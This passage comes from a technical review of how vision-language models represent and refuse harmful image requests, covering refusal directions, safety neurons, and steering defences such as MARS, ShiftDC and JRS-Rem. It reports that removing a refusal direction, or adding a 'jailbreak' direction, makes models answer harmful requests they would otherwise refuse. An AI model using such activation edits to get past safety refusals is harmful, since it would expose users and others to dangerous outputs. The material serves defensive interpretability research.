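For images, much of the growth in effect as more directions are removed comes from disturbing the model in general. Removing 50 random directions lowered refusal by 25 points, nearly half the effect of removing the 50 chosen ones. Removing one chosen direction lowered refusal by 25 points more than removing a random one, and with 50 directions the difference was only 28 points. Li and colleagues argue that the growth remains after subtracting the effect of random directions, but they compare five directions with 50, and five gives one of the lowest differences. In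 Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a single direction may account for most of the effect specific to harmful images.

In the Qwen3-VL models, the image effect grew by 9 to 35 points when the number of directions rose from five to 50. The growth could be a sign of a more complex visual mechanism, but without a random control for each model, it isn't clear how much of it comes from general disturbance. The team also notes that images may simply vary in more ways than text, whether or not they are harmful.

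We also can't infer how many neurons are involved from the number of directions, because a signal can lie along one direction while depending on much of the model. Siu and colleagues found that they needed 28–48% of the attention and MLP components in earlier layers to reproduce 88–101% of the effect of removing one refusal direction. Most of the effect also involved about half of the numbers in the hidden state. Refusal of images might work the same way, which would explain why removing one direction had a large effect while the search found few visual neurons.

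### Other studies find shared neurons

By contrast, Yu, Shen and colleagues (2026) report in *SafeNexus* that the models they studied, which accept text, images and audio, share a compact set of safety neurons across all three types of input.

They gave each neuron $i$ an importance score $S_i=\lVert \bar a_i\,w_i\rVert_2$, where $\bar a_i$ is its average activation and $w_i$ is the vector of weights through which it affects the hidden state. For each kind of input, they took the 3% of neurons in each layer that scored highest on harmful requests and removed any that were also in the top 3% on ordinary requests. The neurons that remained for all three kinds of input formed the shared set.

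On a test with images, disabling the image neurons in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B raised the share of harmful answers from 29.7% to 59.1%. Disabling only the shared neurons raised it to 52.1%, and disabling the same number of random neurons raised it to 30.7%. In VITA-1.5, the shared neurons accounted for nearly all the effect. Disabling the shared neurons barely changed scores on a general test.

These results are good evidence that the shared neurons affect safety, but the search was likely to find overlap. Yu and colleagues added a typed instruction to every harmful request, telling the model that the request was unsafe and to refuse it. They didn't add it to the ordinary requests. Neurons that responded to this instruction could therefore appear in the text, image and audio sets even if they didn't respond to harmful images.

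The team added the instruction because their harmful requests were designed to avoid refusal and might not otherwise activate safety neurons. This is a reasonable way to find neurons that help produce refusals, but not to find out whether the same neurons detect harm in both text and images. Their tests also included images containing text, and images paired with harmful typed questions.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Li and colleagues tested each neuron separately, so they could have missed a group of neurons with small individual effects. Yu and colleagues selected neurons by activation and then tested them as a group. Both found that disabling neurons that activate on text can make a model less likely to refuse inputs with images. To settle the remaining disagreement, researchers could repeat the *SafeNexus* search without the added instruction and test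 the resulting neurons on harmful photographs paired with a neutral question.

Attention heads may be a better unit to study than single neurons. Zheng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Spot Risks Before Speaking!*, used probes to find heads that distinguished harmful from safe inputs with images. Disabling 32 of these heads lowered refusal by about 15% and left general ability almost unchanged. An attention head produces many numbers, so a search that tests each number separately could miss the head's role. But the harmful and safe examples came from different sources, so some probes may have learned to detect differences in style.

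Where researchers measure activity can also affect what they find. Li and colleagues measured neuron activity at the last token, where Nikankin and colleagues found the greatest overlap between the components that handle text and those that handle images in ordinary tasks. A neuron that detects harm at a visual token and passes the information on might not stand out at the last token. Such a neuron could be part of a separate visual stage that feeds into a shared refusal mechanism.

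*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that text-only models use partly different neurons to represent harm in conversation and in interactions with tools, though the evidence was less consistent for attention heads. So a vision-language model that uses different neurons for images and typed text doesn't necessarily have a special mechanism for vision.

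### What about diagrams?

Li and colleagues did not test diagrams, but their results for rendered text suggest that diagram labels that are harmful by themselves would often trigger refusal if the model can read them, even when the typed question is neutral.

Qwen3-VL-8B refused 95.1% of the harmful requests rendered as images, but in Yoshida and colleagues' tests it could barely tell which way an arrow pointed. Its high refusal rate may therefore not extend to diagrams that are harmful only because of their arrows.

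To find out whether text safety neurons respond to arrows, researchers would need a model that can read arrows reliably, and pairs of diagrams, one harmful and one harmless, that differ in a single arrow. If the model refused only the harmful diagram in each pair, they could disable its text safety neurons and see whether it still refused that diagram.

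## Does a refusal direction found in text work on images?

Li and colleagues found few neurons that individually affect whether a model refuses images, but a direction can carry a signal that no single neuron does. Researchers usually compute the refusal direction from typed requests. If it also works on images, some of what a model learned from typed safety examples already extends to them.

### Subtracting one average from another

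Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, computed the direction for 13 text-only chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They gave each model 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the hidden states at the tokens between the instruction and the answer. In each layer $\ell$, they subtracted one average from the other:

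$$r^\ell=\mu^\ell_{\text{refused}}-\mu^\ell_{\text{answered}},\qquad \hat r^\ell=\frac{r^\ell}{\lVert r^\ell\rVert}$$

The second step scales the direction to length 1, so $h\cdot\hat r$ measures how far any hidden state $h$ lies in the direction of refusal.

Arditi and colleagues sorted the instructions by whether they were harmful, which for these models nearly matches whether the model refused. D'Incà and colleagues also checked the answers and kept only the harmful requests that the model refused and the harmless ones that it answered. Both methods produce data in which harm and refusal occur together, so the direction can represent some of each.

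The researchers ran two causal interventions to test whether the models use the direction. Adding $r$ at one layer made the models refuse harmless instructions. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Removing the component along $\hat r$ from every hidden state made the models answer harmful instructions that they normally refused. The researchers had tried a candidate direction from every layer and token position, and these results are for the most effective one.

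The word "single" in the paper's title turned out to be too strong. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched directly for directions with the right causal effects instead of taking averages. They required that adding more of a direction make refusal more likely, and that removing it stop refusals of harmful requests without changing answers to harmless ones. They found whole cones of such directions:

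$$\mathcal R_N=\Big\{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lambda_i b_i \;:\; \lambda_i\ge 0\Big\}\setminus\{0\}$$

The vectors $b_1,\dots,b_N$ are at right angles to one another, and their mixtures with non-negative weights form a cone of directions that all control refusal. The vectors still aren't necessarily independent, because a change along one can affect another in later layers. If one direction found in text fails on images, another in the same cone might still work.

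### Three senses of transfer

Saying that a text direction "transfers" to images can mean that it can be read from the model's activations on images, that it can be used to steer the model, or that it is active without intervention. Each meaning needs a different test.

| Sense | Test | What a positive result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | Compare the component along the text direction for harmful and harmless images | Whether the model uses the difference |
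| Able to steer | Add the text direction while the model processes an image, and check for refusal | Whether the model ever produces this signal by itself |
| Active in normal operation | Take images that the model refuses unaided, remove the direction, and check whether refusals fall | Whether other components also contribute |

A direction that detects a behaviour well can be poor at controlling it. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) compared the directions that detect and control a behaviour in text models. For the format of an answer, the two were almost the same. For made-up answers about things that don't exist, they were about 83 degrees apart, so knowing one would be little help in finding the other.

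A signal can also be read and used to steer a model without being active. *TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026) contains 1,404 pairs of simulated videos with questions about physical events. In each pair, one question is answerable and the other is not, because a wall hides the outcome, the video stops too early, or the question makes no sense.

Probes trained on the hidden states of Qwen3-VL-8B to detect one kind of unanswerable case could often detect another. The best probe scored an unanswerable case higher than an answerable one 91% of the time, and 87% of the time when the team used only cases where the model had confidently answered anyway. Yet with an ordinary prompt, the model declined only 28% of the unanswerable questions.

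The team then computed an "evidence is missing" direction in the same way as a refusal direction and added it to the model's hidden states for answerable cases. With the ordinary prompt, the share of questions the model declined rose only from 0% to 1%. With a prompt that allowed "I don't know", it rose from 11% to 54%. So when steering fails, the prompt may be blocking the response even if the direction is right.

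### Amplifying the text direction on images

D'Incà and colleagues ran the most direct test of text refusal directions on images. They computed the direction from up to 100 harmful and 100 harmless typed requests, using the hidden state at the last token of the input. They then asked Qwen3-VL-8B, Gemma 3 4B and InternVL3.5-8B to caption safe and unsafe pictures while amplifying whatever component each hidden state already had:

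$$h'=h+\alpha\,(h\cdot\hat r)\,\hat r$$

With $\alpha=1$, this doubles the component, so a state on the refusal side moves further towards refusal and one on the other side moves further away. If harmful images have larger components than safe ones, the rule should affect them more.

In the vast majority of layers, the models refused unsafe images more often than safe ones. But the layers that produced the most refusals of unsafe images could also produce many refusals of safe ones. At layer 10 of Gemma 3, for example, the rule made the model refuse 96.4% of safe images. Raising $\alpha$ made the other two models refuse more images of both kinds, and it eventually lowered all three models' accuracy on ordinary questions. Gemma 3's refusal of unsafe images was already getting worse at $\alpha=2$.

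The reason is that, at the layer D'Incà and colleagues examined in Gemma 3, the hidden states for both safe and unsafe images had large components along the refusal direction. They attribute this to a shift that all images add to the last token, which overlaps with the refusal direction.

Yet without steering, the three models refused at most 0.5% of the safe images. A model would probably refuse a typed request whose hidden state was that far towards refusal. The same component must therefore affect later layers differently when it comes from an image, perhaps because other parts of the hidden state offset it.

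### Re-centring on coloured images

D'Incà and colleagues corrected for the shared component without using any harmful images. They ran the model on 128 randomly coloured images, averaged the hidden states to get a neutral mean $\mu_{\text{neu}}$, and subtracted it from the state for each new image:

$$h_c=h-\mu_{\text{neu}}$$

An example with only two dimensions shows what this does. Let the refusal direction be $(1,0)$ and the neutral mean $(3,5)$. A safe image has the hidden state $(2.5,5.5)$ and an unsafe one has $(4.5,5.5)$. The cosine measures how closely a state points along the refusal direction, from 1 for the same direction to −1 for the opposite one. For the safe image it is

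$$\frac{2.5}{\sqrt{2.5^2+5.5^2}}\approx 0.41$$

| | State before | Component | Cosine | State after | Component | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe image | (2.5, 5.5) | 2.5 | 0.41 | (−0.5, 0.5) | −0.5 | −0.71 |
| Unsafe image | (4.5, 5.5) | 4.5 | 0.63 | (1.5, 0.5) | 1.5 | 0.95 |

Before the subtraction, both images have components that point towards refusal. Doubling the safe image's component moves it from 2.5 to 5.0, further towards refusal than the unsafe image was originally, which is how the simple rule can make a model refuse almost everything. After the subtraction, the two components are on opposite sides of zero, so a rule can treat the images differently.

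The distance between the two components is 2 both before and after. Subtracting the same vector from every state can't change it:

$$(h_{\text{unsafe}}-\mu_{\text{neu}})\cdot\hat r-(h_{\text{safe}}-\mu_{\text{neu}})\cdot\hat r=(h_{\text{unsafe}}-h_{\text{safe}})\cdot\hat r$$

D'Incà and colleagues measure separation by the gap between average cosines. This gap grew across layers and models after re-centring, from 0.22 to 1.66 in the example. Re-centring supplies a sensible zero point, but the safety-relevant structure was already readable in the original states, because a classifier that could set its own threshold along the refusal direction would do equally well before and after. This contradicts their conclusion that re-centring recovers structure the original states lacked.

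That zero point depends on the neutral images. If their mean were $(2,5)$, the safe image would have a component of 0.5 and would count as unsafe. If it were $(5,5)$, the unsafe image would have a component of −0.5 and would count as safe.

### Steering only on one side of zero

The full method is called MARS, for Modality-Agnostic Refusal Steering. It leaves a hidden state alone unless its re-centred component is positive:

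$$s=\max(0,\;h_c\cdot\hat r)\,\hat r,\qquad \bar h=h+\frac{\rho}{\lVert s\rVert+\epsilon}\,s$$

Here $\rho$ is the distance from $h_c$ to the nearer of two text averages, one for refused requests and one for answered requests. The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. Limiting the step to $\rho$ is meant to keep the state within a region that the text examples cover.

In the example, the safe image's component is −0.5, so its state doesn't change. If the nearer text average were 2 units from the unsafe image's state, that state would move from $(4.5,5.5)$ to $(6.5,5.5)$.

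Dividing by the length of $s$ cancels out the size of the component. Except when the component is very close to zero, the rule therefore either moves an image the full distance $\rho$ or doesn't move it at all. An image with a component of 0.1 moves as far as one with a component of 10. A small error in the neutral mean can thus cause a full intervention where there would otherwise be none.

MARS intervenes at only one layer, which it chooses by adding three scores, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1 across the layers. None of the scores uses a harmful image. The first is the cosine between refusal directions from two separate collections of typed requests. The second is how often a request lies nearer to the text average for its own class, harmful or harmless. The third is how far harmless requests fall on the safe side of the midpoint between the two averages.

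This procedure selected layer 26 in Gemma 3, layer 23 in Qwen3-VL and layer 25 in InternVL3.5. Under the simple rule, refusal of unsafe images had peaked at layers 31, 16 and 19 in the same models. The rules differ, so the layers needn't match, but a model's "refusal layer" evidently depends on how researchers look for it.

### What the method achieved

The table shows how often the models refused to caption safe and unsafe pictures, and their accuracy on MMMU-Pro, a set of college-level questions with images. All figures are percentages.

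| Model | Safe, unsteered | Safe, MARS | Safe, no re-centring | Unsafe, unsteered | Unsafe, MARS | MMMU-Pro, unsteered | MMMU-Pro, MARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.1 | 1.3 | 4.0 | 18.2 | 43.3 | 26.5 | 26.6 |
| Molmo2 8B | 0.1 | 7.3 | 99.2 | 0.2 | 68.1 | 34.8 | 34.8 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.5 | 10.3 | 63.9 | 11.2 | 70.4 | 36.5 | 36.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.1 | 2.2 | 14.8 | 14.2 | 78.5 | 39.3 | 39.3 |
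| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.1 | 0.6 | 5.3 | 22.9 | 51.1 | 35.6 | 24.5 |

In all five models, MARS raised refusal of unsafe images much more than refusal of safe ones. Without re-centring, Molmo2 refused nearly every safe image, as expected from the switch if almost all images started on the refusal side. Eight coloured images worked about as well as 128. Steering every layer instead of one made Gemma 3 and Molmo2 refuse fewer than 1% of the unsafe images and lose accuracy on MMMU-Pro.

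Text directions transfer less well without such corrections. AdaSteer, a steering method designed for text-only models, raised the refusal rate for unsafe images by at most 4.4 points on the same test. SASA, which trains a safety classifier on harmful images as well as text, made Gemma 3 refuse 90.0% of unsafe images but also 71.1% of safe ones.

Describing an unsafe picture can be harmless, so refusing to caption one isn't always right, and the captioning test is better evidence of selectivity than of protection. D'Incà and colleagues also tested requests for help with harmful activities shown in pictures that contained text. When the typed question was neutrally worded, the models refused between 16.7% and 65.3% of these requests without steering and between 59.2% and 99.5% with MARS. A separate classifier also rated more of the answers safe with MARS. For Gemma 3, the share rose from 37.4%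 to 82.1%.

The direction even had some effect on video. On harmful videos with harmless-sounding questions, the refusal rate rose from 28.8% to 88.2% for Qwen3-VL but only from 4.7% to 11.9% for InternVL3.5. LLaVA-1.5, an older model, refused only 33% of the harmful typed requests, but a direction based on those refusals still raised its refusal rate on unsafe pictures by 28.1 percentage points.

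The clearest failure is Qwen3.5, whose accuracy fell from 35.6% to 24.5% on MMMU-Pro and from 50.8% to 38.2% on the related MMMU. It lost about 31% of its correct answers on the first and about 25% on the second, though D'Incà and colleagues call this modest over-refusal. It refused only 0.6% of the safe pictures in the captioning test, so a low refusal rate on that test doesn't guarantee a low rate on other harmless images.

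### Refusal directions built from images and questions

Other teams have computed refusal directions from examples that include images. Most of these studies are about harmless requests, which makes it easier to separate refusal from harm.

In *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026) used questions that can't be answered from the image, such as those with a false premise. They took the average hidden state for questions that a model naturally refused and subtracted the average for those it naturally answered, matching the two groups by type of question. They added this difference to the hidden states of InternVL3-2B, InternVL3-8B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 900 new questions.

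Refusal rose by 1.1 to 15.1 points in all 21 combinations of model and prompt. In the two prompt conditions with controls, the real direction raised refusal by 4.9 to 11.9 points more than a random direction or one computed after shuffling the answered and refused labels. None of the models refused any of 704 requests to describe an image, and accuracy on MMMU changed by less than half a point.

Of the new refusals, 42.6% to 81.6% correctly cited missing evidence, while safety-based refusals replaced answers on at most 1.1% of questions. Even so, Suresh and colleagues conclude only that the direction can control refusal, not that an unmodified model uses it to decide whether an image contains enough evidence. MARS would need similar controls, because its reported ablations remove re-centring, the gate or the choice of layer but never replace the refusal direction with a random one.

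In *When Safety Overrides Vision*, Gupta and Chakraborty (2026) asked models ordinary questions about images, with and without an instruction to abstain when the answer was uncertain, and compared hidden states at the first word of the response. The refusal direction separated abstentions from answers strongly in Qwen3-VL-8B, moderately in LLaVA-v1.6 and hardly at all in Phi-3-Vision. Suppressing the refusal-related signal still restored answers in all three models, so the direction can affect Phi-3-Vision's behavior even though it barely separates that model's abstentions from its answers. The direction may partly encode the first word itself, since abstentions and answers usually begin differently.

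A separate component can also make refusal selective. In *Steering to Say No*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) wanted models to refuse questions on topics outside a chosen scope. They built a vector by comparing hidden states with and without the start of a refusal, such as "Sorry," placed after the question, and then trained a small network to apply the vector. Without a mechanism to protect permitted questions, the model refused 95.0% of questions outside the scope and 97.0% of those within it. With a learned gate and related training terms, it still refused 95.0% of questions outside the scope but only 0.5% of those within it.

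Pramono and colleagues come closest to comparing text and images directly. They took a direction from questions that were impossible to answer even though the video was fully visible, and used it to steer responses to other videos. In one case, this made the model decline every answerable question. The cosine between the directions for impossible questions and hidden outcomes was only 0.25, so quite different directions can have similar effects. But the direction from videos that stopped too early worked well only on videos of the same kind, so two visual causes of the same behaviour can differ more than a textual and a visual one.

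### Is refusal one thing?

These studies use "refusal" for declining harmful requests, admitting that evidence is missing, and staying within a topic. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared 11 categories of refusal in three text-only models. The categories included crime, hate speech, professional advice, incomplete requests, requests beyond the model's abilities, and mistaken refusals of harmless requests.

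In Gemma 2 9B, the directions for different categories of refusal typically had cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 with one another, and a few pairs were almost at right angles. Safety refusals formed one cluster, and refusals of vague or impossible requests formed another. But adding any of the directions had nearly the same effect. At the chosen strength, the model refused 92–100% of the prompts it should refuse and 93–100% of the harmless ones.

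The choice of direction mainly affected the wording of the refusals. Steering with the direction for incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion, while safety directions produced warnings about harm or illegality. Joad and colleagues also decomposed the hidden states into features and found a small core shared by many types of refusal, plus features specific to a topic or style. Removing the safety direction left about 30–50% of the refusals in categories unrelated to safety intact, so the shared core doesn't account for all refusals.

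Refusals produced by adding a fixed amount of a refusal direction are therefore weak evidence that a model recognises harm. If a direction from incomplete requests makes a model refuse nearly everything, a direction from harmful text could make it refuse images regardless of their content. MARS differs because it bases the intervention on the size or sign of each image's own component along the text direction. Its selectivity is evidence that this component reflects whether an image is harmful, though the refusals themselves may come from a more general mechanism.

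Researchers could test this by keeping the harmful-text direction as the gate that selects images, but steering with a different direction, such as the one for incomplete requests. If the model still refused mostly unsafe images, the selectivity would come from the gate.

Even a good gate may detect a weak tendency to refuse as well as signs of harm. According to *Minionese* (2026), Zhao and colleagues found a harmfulness direction at the instruction and a separate refusal direction at the tokens after it. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a cosine of only 0.16 between the two in the text model GPT-OSS. MARS measures the hidden state at the last token, so the difference it detects between safe and unsafe images could reflect both.

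### Is the text direction active without steering?

There is much weaker evidence that a text direction is active on images in normal operation. On the captioning test, the re-centred states separated safe from unsafe images, yet the unsteered models answered at least 77% of the unsafe ones. The difference between the states was usually not enough to cause refusal, though it could explain some of the refusals that occurred.

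*Security Tensors as a Cross-Modal Bridge* (2025) compared pairs of normal requests with pairs in which one request was malicious, layer by layer in LLaMA-3.2-Vision. For typed requests, the two kinds of pair diverged clearly in layers 9 to 20. When the harmful content was in an image, the same layers showed no significant divergence. This suggests that the layers involved in text safety respond little to harmful images. However, comparing whole hidden states could miss a small difference along one direction, the kind that re-centring makes usable.

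A direct test would remove the text direction while a model views images it refuses unaided. If refusals fell much more than after removing a random direction, the text direction would be helping to cause them. The closest existing evidence comes from single neurons. Li and colleagues disabled neurons they had found with typed requests, and most of the models they tested then refused harmful images less often.

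### From photographs to diagrams

No published study appears to have applied a text refusal direction to flowcharts or other diagrams with harmful content. D'Incà and colleagues' safety tests used photographs, other pictures of scenes, images with embedded text, and videos. The results for photographs don't show whether the direction responds to an instruction conveyed by a diagram's layout.

Given the results for embedded text, the direction would probably respond to a diagram whose labels are harmful by themselves. But re-centring on the neutral mean could make the model refuse harmless diagrams. A randomly coloured image has no lines, boxes or words, so a harmless flowchart may differ from it in ways unrelated to safety. Suppose a harmless flowchart has the state $(3.8,6)$ in the two-dimensional example. Re-centring gives $(0.8,1)$, which is on the refusal side, so MARS would push the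 model at full strength to refuse the flowchart.

An effect of this kind may partly explain Qwen3.5's losses on MMMU and MMMU-Pro, because both tests include charts and diagrams. D'Incà and colleagues don't break down the losses by type of image, so other causes are possible. Averaging over harmless diagrams instead of coloured images would give a more suitable zero point.

The choice of neutral mean doesn't affect a comparison between two diagrams that differ in a single arrow, because subtracting the same vector from both leaves the difference between their components unchanged. If reversing the arrow turns a safe procedure into a dangerous one, the dangerous version should have the larger component along the text direction. A single pair could differ by accident, so the dangerous version would have to have the larger component consistently across many procedures, including ones where reversing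 the arrow makes the procedure safe.

Information about which way the arrow points would also have to reach the token where researchers take the measurement. In Yoshida and colleagues' flowcharts, information about arrows was readable at Qwen3-VL-8B's question tokens in the middle layers but had faded by the last layer. MARS measures the same model at the last token of the input, at layer 23 of 36. If the information about the arrow hasn't reached that token by that layer, the refusal direction can't respond to it, even if it works well on photographs.

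## Does the model miss the harm, or recognise it and still answer?

The refusal direction alone can't show whether a model failed to recognise harm or recognised it but still answered. Two papers disagree about which of these explains harmful answers to requests with images.

Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, argue that an image makes harmful requests look safe to the model. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, argue that the model recognises the harm but enters a state in which it doesn't refuse. Both teams relied heavily on the older model LLaVA-1.5-7B and took requests from MM-SafetyBench, a benchmark of harmful requests with images.

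### Requests whose harm is in the image

Zou and colleagues took 160 requests from eight clearly harmful categories, including fraud and physical harm. The typed words were harmless and referred to an image that carried the harm. Each request had three versions, in which the image showed a generated scene, harmful words, or both. The team made matching versions of 160 ordinary requests. They also made a text-only version of every request by replacing the image with a model-written description.

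They then trained linear probes to separate safe requests from unsafe ones, using the hidden state at the last token in LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B. On the text-only versions, the probes were about 90% accurate in the middle layers. Probes trained and tested on the image versions were only about 65% accurate, where guessing would give 50%. The test set had 32 requests of each kind, so the 65% figure could be off by several points.

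Most of the mistakes went one way. A probe trained on text and tested on images labelled about 95% of the safe requests as safe, but also about 70% of the unsafe ones. To see whether this was related to harmful answers, the team computed two vectors in each layer:

$$s=\mu^{\text{text}}_{\text{safe}}-\mu^{\text{text}}_{\text{unsafe}},\qquad m=\mu^{\text{image}}_{\text{unsafe}}-\mu^{\text{text}}_{\text{unsafe}}$$

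The vector $s$ points from unsafe to safe text, so it is roughly the refusal direction reversed. The vector $m$ is the average change in hidden states when an image replaces its description. The cosine between $s$ and $m$ was above 0.7 for requests that received a harmful answer and below 0.2 for requests that the model refused. Blank images also moved hidden states towards the safe side, so part of the change seems to come from the presence of an image rather than its content.

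Zou and colleagues' defence, ShiftDC, removes the part of the change that lies along $s$:

$$\hat h=h_{\text{image}}-\frac{(h_{\text{image}}-h_{\text{text}})\cdot s}{\lVert s\rVert^2}\,s$$

This gives the request the same position along $s$ as its text-only version and changes nothing else. If the text-only version is at −2 and the image version is at +1, ShiftDC moves the image version back to −2. The method therefore depends on the description. If a description of a flowchart leaves out the arrow that makes it dangerous, the text-only version will look safe too, so ShiftDC won't make the request look unsafe.

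For LLaVA-1.5-7B with rendered text, ShiftDC lowered the share of harmful answers from 69.3% to 39.7%. The team counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as harmful. The remaining share is high mainly because the benchmark includes questions about law, finance and health, which the model nearly always answered with or without the defence. For illegal activity alone, the share fell from 70.3% to 6.4%.

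The team also asked the models directly whether each request was harmful. With ShiftDC, accuracy on the image versions rose to about the level for text. On three sets of harmless requests, the share wrongly called harmful rose by at most 1.6 points, so ShiftDC hadn't just made the models answer "yes" to everything. These answers are better evidence about recognition than the refusal rates, because they measure the model's judgement of harm separately from its decision to answer.

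### Requests whose typed words stay harmful

Wei and colleagues object that experiments that move the harm into an image also change the typed words, so the new wording may explain why the model answers. They add that some harms, such as fraud or privacy violations, are hard to recognise from a picture alone. They therefore kept the typed request harmful and added an image. On the HADES benchmark, even a blank image raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's share of harmful answers by 28 percentage points.

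They analysed 7,290 harmful requests and 3,000 harmless ones in LLaVA-1.5-7B, ShareGPT4V-7B and InternVL-Chat-19B, sorting the harmful requests by whether the model refused or answered. In the middle and later layers, linear probes on the last token distinguished harmless, refused and answered requests almost perfectly. Of the two directions along which the hidden states varied most, one separated harmful from harmless requests and the other separated refused from answered ones. On this evidence, the models distinguished the harmful requests they answered from harmless ones. Many of the harmful answers also contained warnings.

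Wei and colleagues call a harmful answer a jailbreak. They define a jailbreak direction $d$, and measure how far the image shift moves a request along it:

$$d=\frac{\mu_{\text{answered}}-\mu_{\text{refused}}}{\lVert\mu_{\text{answered}}-\mu_{\text{refused}}\rVert},\qquad j=(h_{\text{image}}-h_{\text{no image}})\cdot d$$

Both averages come from harmful requests with images. The team's defence, JRS-Rem, subtracts $j\,d$ from the hidden state whenever the ratio of $j$ to the length of the whole image shift is above 0.2. For harmless requests, this ratio is usually below 0.1, so the defence rarely affects them.

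The jailbreak direction affects whether the model refuses. On HADES images that combined a scene with rendered keywords, using JRS-Rem to remove the component along this direction lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's share of harmful answers from 84.9% to 12.4%. Removing an equally large component along a random direction lowered it only to 84.2%. Adding the jailbreak direction to the hidden states of requests the model had refused, at the average strength seen in jailbreaks, turned 79.9% of the refusals into harmful answers, compared with 1.6% for a random direction.

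### Why the two papers can disagree

The papers use the same model but ask about different situations.

| | Zou and colleagues | Wei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Typed words | Harmless by themselves | Harmful by themselves |
| Role of the image | Carries the harm | Accompanies harm already in the words |
| Comparison for each image | The typed words plus a description of the image | The typed words alone |
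| Main direction | From unsafe to safe text | From refused to answered harmful requests |
| Explanation of harmful answers | The model underestimates the harm | The model recognises the harm but doesn't refuse |

A model can recognise harm in the typed words without using the image, so evidence that it does is of little help in judging whether it would recognise harm that only the image conveys. An instruction carried by a diagram's layout is like Zou and colleagues' requests, because the typed part may only ask the model to follow the chart. Wei and colleagues fairly criticise that design as a way to isolate the effect of an image, but the situation it tests is just as relevant to diagrams.

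Wei and colleagues tested JRS-Rem on requests with harmless typed words, using the direction they had computed from harmful ones. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the share of harmful answers fell from 67.2% to 19.1% on MM-SafetyBench and from 67.0% to 35.3% on HADES. But the calculation means something different here, because removing the image also removes the harm. The image shift therefore includes the harmful content itself.

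JRS-Rem moves the hidden state back to where it would be along $d$ without an image. For these requests, that is the position of a harmless but incomplete question. If the model then refuses, the rest of the hidden state may still carry information about the harm, which would support Wei and colleagues' explanation. Alternatively, moving any request that far along $d$ may cause a refusal. Applying a subtraction of the same size to harmless requests would help to distinguish these two explanations. The result might not extend to diagrams, because all the images in this test contained rendered keywords naming the harm.

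Zou and colleagues' probes could barely separate safe from unsafe requests with images, while Wei and colleagues' probes separated them almost perfectly. The harmful typed words probably explain much of this difference. Another reason could be that Zou and colleagues made rendered-text versions of the safe requests to match the unsafe ones, while Wei and colleagues took their harmless requests unchanged from a general training collection. Wei and colleagues' probes could therefore have relied on differences in wording or picture style unrelated to harm.

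### Harm and refusal at different tokens

Research on text-only models suggests another way to reconcile the papers. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found the separate directions for harmfulness and refusal. They compared hidden states at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the whole input, which comes a few formatting tokens later.

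Requests clustered by whether they were harmful at the end of the instruction, whether or not the model went on to refuse them, and by whether the model would refuse at the end of the input. So a harmful request that the model was about to answer resembled other harmful requests at the end of the instruction, but resembled ordinary, answerable requests at the end of the input.

Zou and colleagues took their measurements at the last token. If vision-language models work in the same way, a harmful request could look safe there only because the model was about to answer it, even though the harm was still visible a few tokens earlier. Repeating their probes at the end of the instruction would show whether the harm signal is missing. Their direct question about harm doesn't depend on the choice of token, so this problem doesn't affect it.

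Zhao and colleagues tested the difference causally by adding a question to harmless instructions that asked the model to answer "Certainly" or "No" to whether the instruction could cause harm. Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the model's answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". They interpret the unchanged answer as a sign that the model still judged the instruction harmless.

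In an online discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a reader pointed out a weakness in that interpretation, which is that answering "No" isn't the same as declining to answer. The paper's team suggested in reply that the refusal direction may work in a shallow way, by making words associated with refusal more likely. If so, it would favour "No" whatever the model's judgement of harm, so the unchanged answer is weak evidence that the judgement stayed the same. The change to "Certainly" is more convincing, because a tendency towards refusal words would have made that answer less likely.

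Other work on text models also separates the harm signal from the refusal signal. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) examined a multilingual model in which the harm signal was weak and clearest in the middle layers. The change that accompanied refusal grew much larger in later layers and was almost at right angles to the harm direction, with cosines of at most 0.10. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) reports that probes can detect harmful requests in base models, and that instruction training strengthens the later step that produces refusal.

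A vision-language model could therefore learn about harmful things from its general training on images, but learn to refuse mainly from typed requests. Wei and colleagues' explanation would then be plausible for images too. But it depends on the harm signal being present for images, which the text studies can't show.

### Does the jailbreak direction show recognition?

Wei and colleagues found that the image shift went further along the jailbreak direction for answered requests than for refused ones. They take this as support for their explanation, but the way they defined the direction makes the result likely. On the examples used to compute $d$, the difference between the average shifts is

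$$\bar j_{\text{answered}}-\bar j_{\text{refused}}=\lVert\mu_{\text{answered}}-\mu_{\text{refused}}\rVert-(\mu'_{\text{answered}}-\mu'_{\text{refused}})\cdot d$$

where $\mu'$ is the average for the same requests without images. Suppose the answered and refused groups are 4 units apart along $d$ with images and 1 unit apart without them. Their average shifts must then differ by 3 units. The shift could fail to be larger for answered requests only if the two groups were already at least as far apart before anyone added an image.

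The direction isn't specific to one dataset. Directions computed from two other benchmarks worked about as well in JRS-Rem, with shares of harmful answers within 1.7 percentage points of those for the original direction. Directions computed from single categories of harm also worked on the other categories. Together with the random controls, these tests are good evidence that $d$ helps control whether LLaVA-1.5-7B refuses.

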